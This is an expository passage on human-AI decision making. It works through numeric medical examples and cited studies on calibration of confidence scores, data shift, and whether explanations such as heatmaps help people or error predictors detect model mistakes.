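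Whether two pieces of information are substitutes depends on the decision. Suppose half of 100 patients are ill and two tests are each right 80% of the time, independently given whether the patient is ill. When not treating has a payoff of 0.5, either test alone raises the total payoff by 15, and so do both together. When not treating has a payoff of 0.9, neither test alone raises the total payoff, because one positive result only brings the probability of illness to 0.8. Two positive results bring it to 0.94, so both tests together raise the total payoff by 1.4.

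Suppose one of these tests is the system's input and the other is the doctor's evidence. At the higher threshold the tests are complements, but explaining the system's test adds nothing beyond the system's score, because the tests are independent given the state. A human-AI team can therefore outperform both of its members without explanations. An explanation helps only if the score leaves out details of the input that matter given the doctor's evidence.

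Whether signals are substitutes also depends on how performance is measured. Chen and Waggoner show that signals that are independent given the state are always substitutes under the logarithmic scoring rule, but not always under the Brier score. In their example, the state has a prior probability of 0.9 and two signals are each right 80% of the time. One signal lowers the expected Brier score by 0.015, while both together lower it by 0.034, more than twice as much. One contrary signal lowers the probability to 0.69, and two lower it to 0.36.

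### What agreement between doctor and system means

A doctor and a model can still have something to learn from each other when the doctor's own probability usually matches the score. In the two-coin example, the person and the system agree on 0.5 every time, although they could be certain if they combined what they know. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner use this example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) to ask when two ideal reasoners who agree are also close to what they would believe if they shared all their evidence.

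Their answer is a condition they call *rectangle substitutes*. Learning one person's signal must reduce expected squared error at least as much for someone who does not know the other's signal as for someone who does. This must still hold after any partial disclosure of the two signals. Under this condition, if the average squared difference between the two estimates is at most 4ε, each estimate's average squared distance from the fully informed one is at most 10ε^(1/3).

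The theorem implies that, for evidence of this type, a doctor and a system could reach nearly the best estimate by exchanging only probabilities, without reasons, until they agreed. But the guarantee is loose, because two estimates that typically differ by only 0.002 could still be about 0.3 away from the fully informed estimate. Frongillo and colleagues describe the condition as quite strong in one sense, because it must hold for every partial disclosure. Most AI systems also display a score once and do not revise it in response to the doctor's view, so the exchange never takes place.

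### When a higher score should not mean more trust

A doctor may also combine the score badly with her own confidence, even when the two together are all she needs. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's model, the doctor first forms one of a few levels of confidence that the patient is ill and then sees the score. They assume she follows a *monotone* policy, meaning she never becomes less willing to treat as the score or her confidence rises. Their Theorem 3 states that in some tasks with a perfectly calibrated score, every monotone policy falls short of the best policy. This can happen even if the score is the true probability of illness given the system's input and patients are ill more often when the doctor is more confident.

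The table uses invented numbers for the smallest example from their proof. There are 600 patients, 100 in each combination that occurs, and each entry shows how many of those 100 are ill.

| Doctor's own confidence | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The score is calibrated, and the share of ill patients rises with the doctor's confidence, from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.6. When not treating has a payoff of 0.5, the best policy treats the three groups with 80 ill patients, for a total payoff of 390. At a score of 0.5, this policy treats patients about whom the doctor has medium confidence but not those about whom she has high confidence. The best monotone policy treats both groups, for a total payoff of 360.

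The theorem covers monotone policies, so it does not show that the score has lost any information the doctor needs. If she knew the table, she could reach 390 from the score and her own confidence, without an explanation. In the two-coin example, by contrast, no policy that uses the score and the person's coin does better than guessing. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call monotone decision makers rational, but the ideal reader in value-of-information theory follows whatever policy has the highest expected payoff, monotone or not.

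To fix this, they propose calibrating the score separately within each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the system would then show 0.2 or 0.8 for each group, and a doctor who treated everyone above 0.5 would reach 390. They call a score *aligned* with her confidence if the probability of illness never falls when the score or her confidence rises. If, outside a small share of cases, it never falls by more than α, some monotone policy comes within 1.25α of the best payoff per patient, with the payoffs used here.

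To calibrate a score in this way, the developer needs past cases in which doctors recorded their confidence before seeing the score, and each new doctor has to do the same. The system then combines her confidence with its own information, but it can use her knowledge only to the extent that her confidence reflects it. In the two-coin example, the person's confidence is always 0.5, so calibrating within levels of confidence leaves the score at 0.5. To do better, she would have to tell the system what her coin shows or learn what the system's coin shows.

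Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of misalignment in existing data on 471 people who did one or more of four tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or recognising a city from a photograph. People raised their confidence more when the score was higher, whatever they had thought at first, which supports the assumption of monotone policies. The city task had the best alignment, and it was the only task in which people with the score separated the two outcomes better than the score alone did. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways.

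### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea more directly with an online card game. Of the 703 people recruited, 302 only supplied data for recalibrating the score, and the others formed four groups of about 100. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI system's confidence that the card was red, and could then revise their guess.

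Three groups received the same perfectly calibrated AI confidence, but the researchers varied which cards each group saw. In the first group, which had the poorest alignment, the visible cards included too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI confidence implied, and too many when it had less. The second group's cards had the opposite bias, and the third group's had none. The largest drop in the probability of red as either the participant's or the AI's confidence rose was 0.20 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

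The study measured how often participants' final guess was the more common colour in the pile. In rounds where their first guess was not the more common colour, this rate was at least 0.15 higher in the two better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one. A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the poorly aligned group, but with AI confidence recalibrated within levels of human confidence. Recalibration reduced the largest drop from 0.20 to 0.12, but raised the rate by only about 0.02, whether or not the first guess was the more common colour. The evidence for this increase was weak in rounds where it was not.

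The effect of 0.15 is hard to attribute to alignment alone, because the groups saw different cards and so had different evidence. The fourth group is a cleaner test of the remedy, which had only a small benefit there. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer recalibration or more data. They also report that the best monotone policy was almost equally accurate in every group, while participants' actual accuracy differed more. The limit in Theorem 3 therefore explains little of the difference in participants' accuracy. Misalignment may instead make it harder for people to learn when to rely on the AI system.

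### Testing whether people know more than the input contains

Private information can matter only if people have some. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns this into a statistical test. The hypothesis to reject is that a person's forecast h tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the system's input:

p(s | x, h) = p(s | x)

The logic resembles that of a shuffling test. Suppose 100 patients have the same input and 60 of them are ill. A doctor with the blood test from the earlier example predicts illness for 56 patients, and 48 of those 56 are ill. If we shuffled her predictions at random among the 100 patients, she would correctly predict illness for 34 on average and almost never for 48. Her predictions must therefore reflect something outside the input. A doctor can pass this test while being less accurate overall than the system, and the paper argues that such experts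 may still be worth including.

The paper describes passing the test as only a necessary condition for people and AI systems to complement each other, because someone still has to find a way to use the expertise. That may not require explanations. The doctor with the blood test passes easily, and she needs only the score. Explanations can also help people who fail the test. The doctor who knows the side of the surgery but has not seen the scan can only guess who is ill, so her forecasts would fail even though the heatmap would help her. The test can detect only knowledge that already affects people's forecasts. To find unused knowledge, researchers would have to record the facts people know, such as the side of the surgery, and test whether those facts are related to the outcome after accounting for the input.

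The result is harder to interpret when people act on a case as well as predict it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a similar test to college advising, checking whether advisers' recorded actions are related to later grades or persistence among students for whom the algorithm has the same data. A relationship could mean that advisers noticed something the algorithm lacked, but it could also come from a confounding factor. It would not show that the advisers' actions helped, since an action may make a student's chances worse. The paper therefore recommends looking for other evidence that advisers use information the algorithm lacks, such as qualitative data on how they decide.

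### Why explanations need human intuitions

Besides facts about a case, a person may know things the model doesn't about how the world works in general, such as which marks on a scan are signs of disease. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues' result on readers without intuitions about the task, an explanation cannot reveal the model's errors to someone who lacks this general knowledge.

Suppose a system predicts that 100 patients are ill. For 50 of them it relied on a nodule, and 45 of these are ill. For the other 50 it relied on a collarbone's shadow, and 25 of these are ill. A heatmap shows which feature the system used. A doctor who knows that nodules matter and collarbones don't can expect the first group of predictions to be right more often. If she also knows the rates, seeing the heatmap changes her probability of illness from 0.7 to 0.9 for a nodule or 0.5 for a collarbone.

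A reader with no such intuition knows that one kind of evidence is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. Whatever the heatmap shows, her probability that the prediction is right stays at 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. She learns how the model reached its prediction but nothing about whether it is right. She could find out which kind of evidence is more reliable from feedback on past cases, but then the missing knowledge would come from the feedback.

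When not treating has a payoff of 0.6 per patient, the reader without intuitions treats all 100 patients, for a total payoff of 70. The knowledgeable doctor treats only the 50 with a nodule, for a total of 45 + 30 = 75. Someone who wrongly believed that the collarbone was the reliable sign would treat the other 50, for a total of 25 + 30 = 55. The same heatmap is therefore worth 5, 0 or −15, depending on the reader's prior beliefs. An experiment that recruits people with little knowledge of the task could find no benefit from an explanation that would help specialists.

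Once a doctor has pointed out a piece of general knowledge, such as that collarbones are irrelevant, the developer can correct the model for every later patient, and the heatmap is no longer needed for that purpose. The developer can't do this for private facts, such as which side a patient had surgery on, because they differ between patients. For each patient, the system has to either prompt the doctor to enter the fact or show her enough of its input to apply it herself. A prompt works if the developer knew in advance that the fact would matter. If not, a heatmap highlighting the left lung may remind the doctor that the patient had surgery there.

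## Confidence scores that fail when the data change

A developer can only check calibration on a particular group of patients who received particular care. A score that is calibrated for them may not be calibrated at another hospital, or at the same hospital after doctors change how they treat patients. An ideal reader would interpret the score correctly anywhere, but a real doctor often has only the calibration measured on the old data.

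### A mark on the scan

Suppose the hospital that supplied the training data used a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and this scanner prints a small mark on every image. In the training data, 90% of patients with marked images were ill, so the system learned to give them a score of 0.9. A new hospital sends each patient to whichever scanner is free. Only 50% of its patients with marked images are ill, but the system still gives them a score of 0.9.

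Real models make similar mistakes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so standard tests can miss such problems.

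Suppose 200 patients at the new hospital have a score of 0.9. For 100 of them, the score is based on the mark, and 50 of these patients are ill. For the other 100, it is based on a shadow typical of the disease, and 90 are ill. A heatmap shows the doctor which group each patient is in. She knows that the mark only identifies the scanner, so she ignores the score for the first group and uses the patients' symptoms instead, which suggest a probability of about 0.5. She can do this before the hospital has recorded any outcomes.

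The hospital could instead recalibrate the score on local patients whose outcomes it knows. Since 140 of the 200 patients are ill, all 200 would get a new score of 0.7. The table compares total payoffs on the same scale as in earlier examples.

| Payoff of not treating | Original score | Recalibrated score | Original score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 140 | 150 |
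| 0.8 | 140 | 160 | 170 |

When not treating has a payoff of 0.6, recalibration corrects the confidence score but doesn't change any decision, because 0.7 is still above the threshold. The heatmap is worth 10 because it separates the two groups. A developer who already suspected the mark could get the same value by recalibrating those scans separately.

Recalibrating the score requires outcomes, but not an understanding of why it went wrong. Suppose the hospital learns the outcomes of 20 patients with the mark, and 10 were ill. The 95% confidence interval for the illness rate runs from 0.27 to 0.73. This excludes 0.9 but includes a treatment threshold of 0.6, so the hospital still can't tell whether to treat.

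The doctor can use the heatmap without knowing any outcomes, but she has to be right about the mark. If the new hospital also reserved the portable scanner for its sickest patients, 90 of the 100 might be ill, and she would lose 30 by leaving them untreated at the same threshold. She gains only 10 if she is right, so she should ignore the score only if she is more than 75% sure that the mark is meaningless. The two remedies can also work together, since the hospital can use suspicious heatmaps to choose which patients' outcomes to check first.

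### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Because of how hospitals had treated their patients, a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

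The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought carefully about the rule and said it was probably a real pattern. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it.

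But the decision to send a patient home depends on a different probability from the one the models learned. With x for the patient's features, they estimated

p(death | x, usual care)

and the decision depends on

p(death | x, sent home)

As an invented example, suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 25% would die at home. A score of 0.05 is then calibrated as long as they all receive intensive care. If the hospital sends them home because of the score, their death rate rises to 25% and the score becomes wrong. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer mainly needs to know what will happen under usual care.

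Recalibrating on local outcomes would not solve this problem, because the records contain few patients with asthma who were sent home. To get more such cases, a hospital would have to withhold care from people who need it. Even without such cases, a doctor can see that the rule is dangerous, because she knows why the patients with asthma in the records did well.

The project's researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but decided not to use the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct that weight by hand.

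Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a surface for a few pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. The model was at least as accurate as the unreadable ones. Its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason.

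Experts can plot each curve and edit it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Experts would have to judge by how much, because the data cannot show it. The case is strong evidence that experts can benefit from reading a model before a hospital adopts it. It is weaker evidence that heatmaps help, because a heatmap only approximates a model's calculation, while these curves are the calculation itself.

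### How much calibration worsens on new data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty perform when the data change. More recent studies examine language models that state their confidence in their answers. These models are often overconfident to begin with, as the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found for current commercial models.

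The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, then tested them on new mathematics problems and three other sets of questions: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (factual questions that these models got right only about 5% of the time). The table shows the ECE of the larger model, which has 30 billion weights, after four kinds of training.

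| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Also for calibrated confidence before answering | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| Also for calibrated confidence after answering | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Also for both (CALIBER) | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The second row shows that good calibration can be lost when the data change. In mathematics, the model's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance, so it was giving nearly every answer the same confidence, close to its average accuracy of 0.83. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 0.78 lower, and its calibration error rose by almost as much.

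In the third row, the error was five times as high on TriviaQA as in mathematics, but the AUROC was the same, at 0.81. Ranking answers by confidence was still useful, so recalibration on some labelled TriviaQA questions could correct much of the error. On GPQA the AUROC fell to 0.62, and recalibration could not reverse that drop.

Calibration does not always get worse when the data change. CALIBER's calibration error was almost the same on GPQA as in mathematics. For a smaller model with 7 billion weights, however, it rose from 0.028 in mathematics to 0.093 on GPQA. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained to state its confidence on three sets of questions also became better calibrated on medical and legal questions outside its training.

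A correction fitted to old data can also make confidence scores worse on new data. One method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) worked well on data like those used to fit it, but on different mathematics data it did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities. Changes in the data can make systems too cautious as well. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), researchers used one test to set the confidence a model needed before it could answer. On a second test, this threshold was so strict that two of the models answered nothing. The paper concludes that labelled examples from the new test are necessary.

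In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) reduced the ECE of four small language models by 56–78% by continuing to train them on the questions they received, without the correct answers. But no method that uses only the inputs could reliably correct for the scanner mark. The new hospital's scans could look exactly like the old ones, and only the outcomes would show that the mark no longer goes with illness. Without outcomes, someone would have to know what the mark is to correct for it.

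### Finding a problem without a warning

The doctor in the scanner example knew about the mark. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations expose such problems to people who do not know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

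Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a sound model did not rely on it. The researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With a simple gradient method on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one. On dog photographs, it was higher for the sound model, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A heatmap that highlights the scanner mark may therefore be weak evidence that the model's score depends on the mark. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes heatmaps that highlighted monitor wires and annotations as well as relevant parts of the lungs. The researchers in that study could say only that the model was possibly relying on the wires and annotations.

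In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about misleading signals gave the faulty model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three kinds tested. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw how much the predictions depended on named concepts. That kind of explanation works only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

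Even experts can fail to act on a visible problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which biased AI models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. The result counts against the scanner example, which assumes that a doctor who sees the mark will discount the score. People may understand an explanation without recognising the problem it reveals. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), clearer charts of how features affected a biased model raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations but perceived bias by only 0.22.

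Explanations look more promising when developers analyse many of them together. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared models with and without misleading signals and concluded that some kinds of explanation may reveal such signals even when they are not known in advance. A doctor usually has no model without the problem to compare against. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), a program searched explanations of sound classifiers for recurring patterns. It clearly identified three of the four misleading sounds that the classifiers had learned to use and raised no false alarms. Someone still has to judge whether a recurring pattern is misleading, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes as difficult without knowledge of the subject.

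Once developers suspect a feature, they can test it on labelled cases. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by using examples where a suspicious cue appears without its usual label. In the scanner example, these would be healthy patients with the mark. If the model predicts illness more often for them than for patients without the mark, it is probably relying on the mark. One in ten marked patients in the training data was healthy, so the developer could have run this test before the system reached the new hospital.

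### Explanations that depend on unusual inputs

Another check is to remove the mark from a scan and see whether the score falls. LIME and SHAP also calculate feature weights by altering parts of the input many times. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that the model's scores are often badly calibrated on these altered inputs, which look very different from the training data. If a black square covers the mark and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the square itself may have caused some of the fall.

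They prove how this affects estimates of a feature's importance. Let S be the set of features left unchanged, f_S the model's output when all the others are altered, and Y the correct class. The improvement in prediction from seeing S, measured by logarithmic loss, is

baseline bias + I(f_S; Y) − calibration error of f_S

The baseline bias is the error of the model's output when every feature is altered. If the model were calibrated on all altered inputs, only the mutual information would remain. Otherwise, a useful feature can look unimportant because the model's scores are unreliable when the other features are altered.

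Decker and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but it is too loose to be useful. With SHAP weights for a probability, the limit at 95% confidence is above 4.9, even though the average squared difference between two explanations can never exceed 4.

Decker and colleagues measured calibration error using logarithmic loss, which puts it on a different scale from the ECE. For one image classifier, ResNet50, this error reached 0.418 when they blacked out parts of the image. Ordinary recalibration on unaltered images reduced it to 0.181, but raised another classifier's error from 0.262 to 0.306. When they recalibrated separately for different amounts of alteration, the errors fell to 0.013 and 0.008. The resulting explanations were more stable under tiny changes to the image, and were also better at finding important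 features in tables of data. In one dataset, removing the top three features from the new explanations and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three from the original explanations.

Developers can also make more realistic changes than adding a black square. *RoentMod*, for example, makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find and correct misleading patterns a model has learned. A realistic scan without the mark would show more clearly whether the score depends on the mark.

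Neither method can show whether the mark still predicts illness at the new hospital. The recalibration by Decker and colleagues needs labelled images, and in images from the old hospital, 90% of patients with the mark would still be ill. The heatmap could then correctly show that the mark is important for predicting illness in the old data, but the doctor would still have to know that it doesn't predict illness at her hospital.

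## Testing whether explanations predict model errors better than confidence

A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant mark is a useful warning only if predictions with such heatmaps are wrong more often than their confidence scores imply. Researchers can check this without asking anyone to read a heatmap. They collect past predictions, label each one right or wrong, and train one program to predict the label from the score alone and another to predict it from the score and the explanation. If the second program does better on new cases, the explanation contains evidence of errors that the score leaves out.

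### How the test works

In the metal-marker example, 90 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, but only four of the ten whose heatmap highlights a marker are ill. Suppose another 20 of the 100 scans contain a marker that the system did not rely on. Of these 20 patients, 19 are ill, as are 67 of the 70 whose scans have no marker. The table shows how well an ideal error predictor could do with different signals.

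| What the error predictor sees | Log loss (bits) | AUROC | Accuracy at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Score and heatmap | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Score and presence of a marker | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Score, heatmap and presence of a marker | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

*Log loss* is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, so lower is better. The *AUROC* here measures how well the predictor ranks right predictions above wrong ones. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the system keeps after withholding the most doubtful ones. Here it withholds ten out of 100, so coverage is 90%.

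The third row is there because a simple program could find markers in the scans without any explanation. If the system relied on every marker, the second and third rows would be identical, and the heatmap would only show a fact about the input. That could still help a doctor who does not have the scan. In this example the heatmap is more informative because it also shows whether the system used the marker.

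The last row measures what the heatmap adds to the other two signals. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) recommends this kind of comparison over testing each signal separately, because a signal that does badly by itself can still improve the baseline when added to it.

With R for whether the prediction is right, c for the score and z for the explanation, an ideal predictor's gain in log loss is the *conditional mutual information*:

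H(R | c) − H(R | c, z) = I(R; z | c)

This is 0.14 bits in the example, or 0.08 bits if the predictor already has data on which scans have markers. It is zero exactly when the score is sufficient for judging whether the prediction is right. Even then, an explanation could be valuable when there are more than two states, for instance by showing which alternative to heartburn is most likely.

Real error predictors have to learn from limited data. Hewitt and colleagues show that the gain of one trained predictor over another estimates the information that predictors of that type can use. This equals conditional mutual information only if the type is unrestricted, so an explanation may still be informative even if a simple predictor gains nothing from it. Researchers also need to train the first predictor on the same labelled cases as the others. If they use the raw confidence score instead,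 they will credit the explanation with any improvement that comes from recalibration.

### Ye and Durrett's experiment

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, ran a test of this kind on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They first trained it to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset by selecting a phrase from a passage. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 92.2 on SQuAD but only 62 to 68 on three other datasets: SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage; TriviaQA, which uses text from the web; and HotpotQA, where many questions require several steps of reasoning.

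They also trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on two related tasks. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its accuracy was about 50% on QNLI and about 57% on MRPC, no better than always giving the more common answer.

Ye and Durrett used LIME and SHAP to give each word a weight, then added up the weights by type of word and position. One feature, for example, was the total weight on proper nouns in the question. They then used 500 labelled cases to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from these features whether RoBERTa was right. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data.

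The table compares five ways of ranking RoBERTa's answers. The first uses RoBERTa's highest probability and needs no extra training. The second is a random forest trained on several of RoBERTa's probabilities and, for the question datasets, the lengths of the passage and the answer. The third adds simple word features, which describe the same types of word as the explanation features but don't use the LIME or SHAP weights. The last two add either LIME or SHAP weights to all the features in the third.

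| Dataset | Highest probability | Trained on probabilities | With word features | With LIME | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 59.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

For the first three datasets, the figures are the area under a curve of average F1 against coverage. For the other two, they are the ordinary area under the curve, multiplied by 100.

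The QNLI results show why the extra baselines matter. The predictor with LIME weights beats the raw probability by 41.4 points, but word features alone account for all but 0.6 points of that gain. QNLI has only two possible answers, so predicting whether the model is right amounts to solving the task again, which word features did well.

The weights made a large difference only on SQuAD-Adv. When the system answered only the 25% of questions that looked safest, its F1 was 72.4 with the raw probability, 82.9 with word features and 92.3 with LIME, which is about the same as on ordinary SQuAD questions. The most important feature was the weight on proper nouns in the question. The misleading sentences typically contain the wrong names, so a model that relies on the names in the question is less likely to be misled.

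LIME also helped when there were fewer labelled cases. On SQuAD-Adv, its lead over word features was 3.7 points with 100 cases, 6.7 with 300 and 6.5 with 500. On QNLI, its lead was only 0.1 points with 100 cases.

Developers who can change the model may have a better use for the 500 labelled cases. When Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa further on them, ranking answers by the model's own probability scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the predictor with LIME. On TriviaQA it scored 77.6, slightly below that predictor. Part of the improvement came from better answers, since the curve depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Still, the explanations were most useful for a model that nobody could retrain. They also took a lot of computation, because each question required 2,048 runs of the model.

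### Using explanations to train the score

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, used feature weights while training the model, so that nobody needs an explanation afterwards. They expected a model that recognises strong evidence to put large weights on a few words, and a model that finds none to be less confident. For each training example, let t be the overall size of its weights multiplied by the model's confidence. They compared pairs of examples in which the model got one wrong and the other right, and added a penalty to the training objective:

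max(0, t of the wrong example − t of the right example)²

The table shows the expected calibration error of BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, in percentage points. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The first three datasets match the training data, and the other three contain the same kinds of task from new sources.

| Dataset | BERT | With penalty | BERT, scaled | With penalty, scaled |
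|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| MNLI | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| TPPDB | 8.51 | 7.77 | 7.15 | 1.59 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

The results for RoBERTa were similar, except on QQP after scaling, where the penalty raised the error from 0.88 to 1.16. In an additional experiment on QQP, a penalty based on confidence alone generally left a higher error, which suggests that the weights helped reduce it.

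We can learn little from these figures about whether the new score identifies mistakes. On HellaSWAG, BERT trained with the penalty chose the right answer out of four only 35% of the time, so giving every answer a score of 0.35 would have produced a low calibration error. Li and colleagues do not report how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Written answers and reasoning traces

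Newer language models write out reasons before or alongside an answer, which gives an error predictor far more information than word weights do. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a language model on about 10,000 past answers to multiple-choice questions to predict when Llama 3.1 8B would be right. Its AUROC was 0.735 when given only the question, 0.810 with Llama's answer letter added, and 0.857 with the full written response. The reasoning and wording therefore added 0.047 beyond the question and answer letter.

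This comparison leaves out Llama's own confidence, so it cannot show whether the reasoning adds anything to that score. Xiao and colleagues separately compared a predictor trained on eight models' responses with each model's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was correct. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.849 with the predictor and 0.584 with the model's own confidence. The predictor's advantage was much smaller for the newer Qwen3-32B, at 0.877 to 0.861, because that model's own confidence was already a good guide to whether its answers were correct.

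*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, comes closer to the full test. Kirin recorded the *hidden states* (the numbers inside a model as it processes text) of a model with 2.6 billion weights as it answered logic puzzles. The error predictor used the states from the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. An explanation computed from these states cannot contain more information about errors than they do, though it may be easier to use.

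On a first set of puzzles, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. On a second set, adding the hidden states to the token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When Kirin added simple facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Much of the original gain could therefore have come from information about which puzzles were hard rather than about the model's reasoning.

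To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The predictor ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. However, a simple classifier that read the words of the same 48 tokens scored 75%. The evidence was therefore available in the visible text, without access to the hidden states. On school mathematics problems, the predictor picked the right answer in only 53% of pairs, which is compatible with chance.

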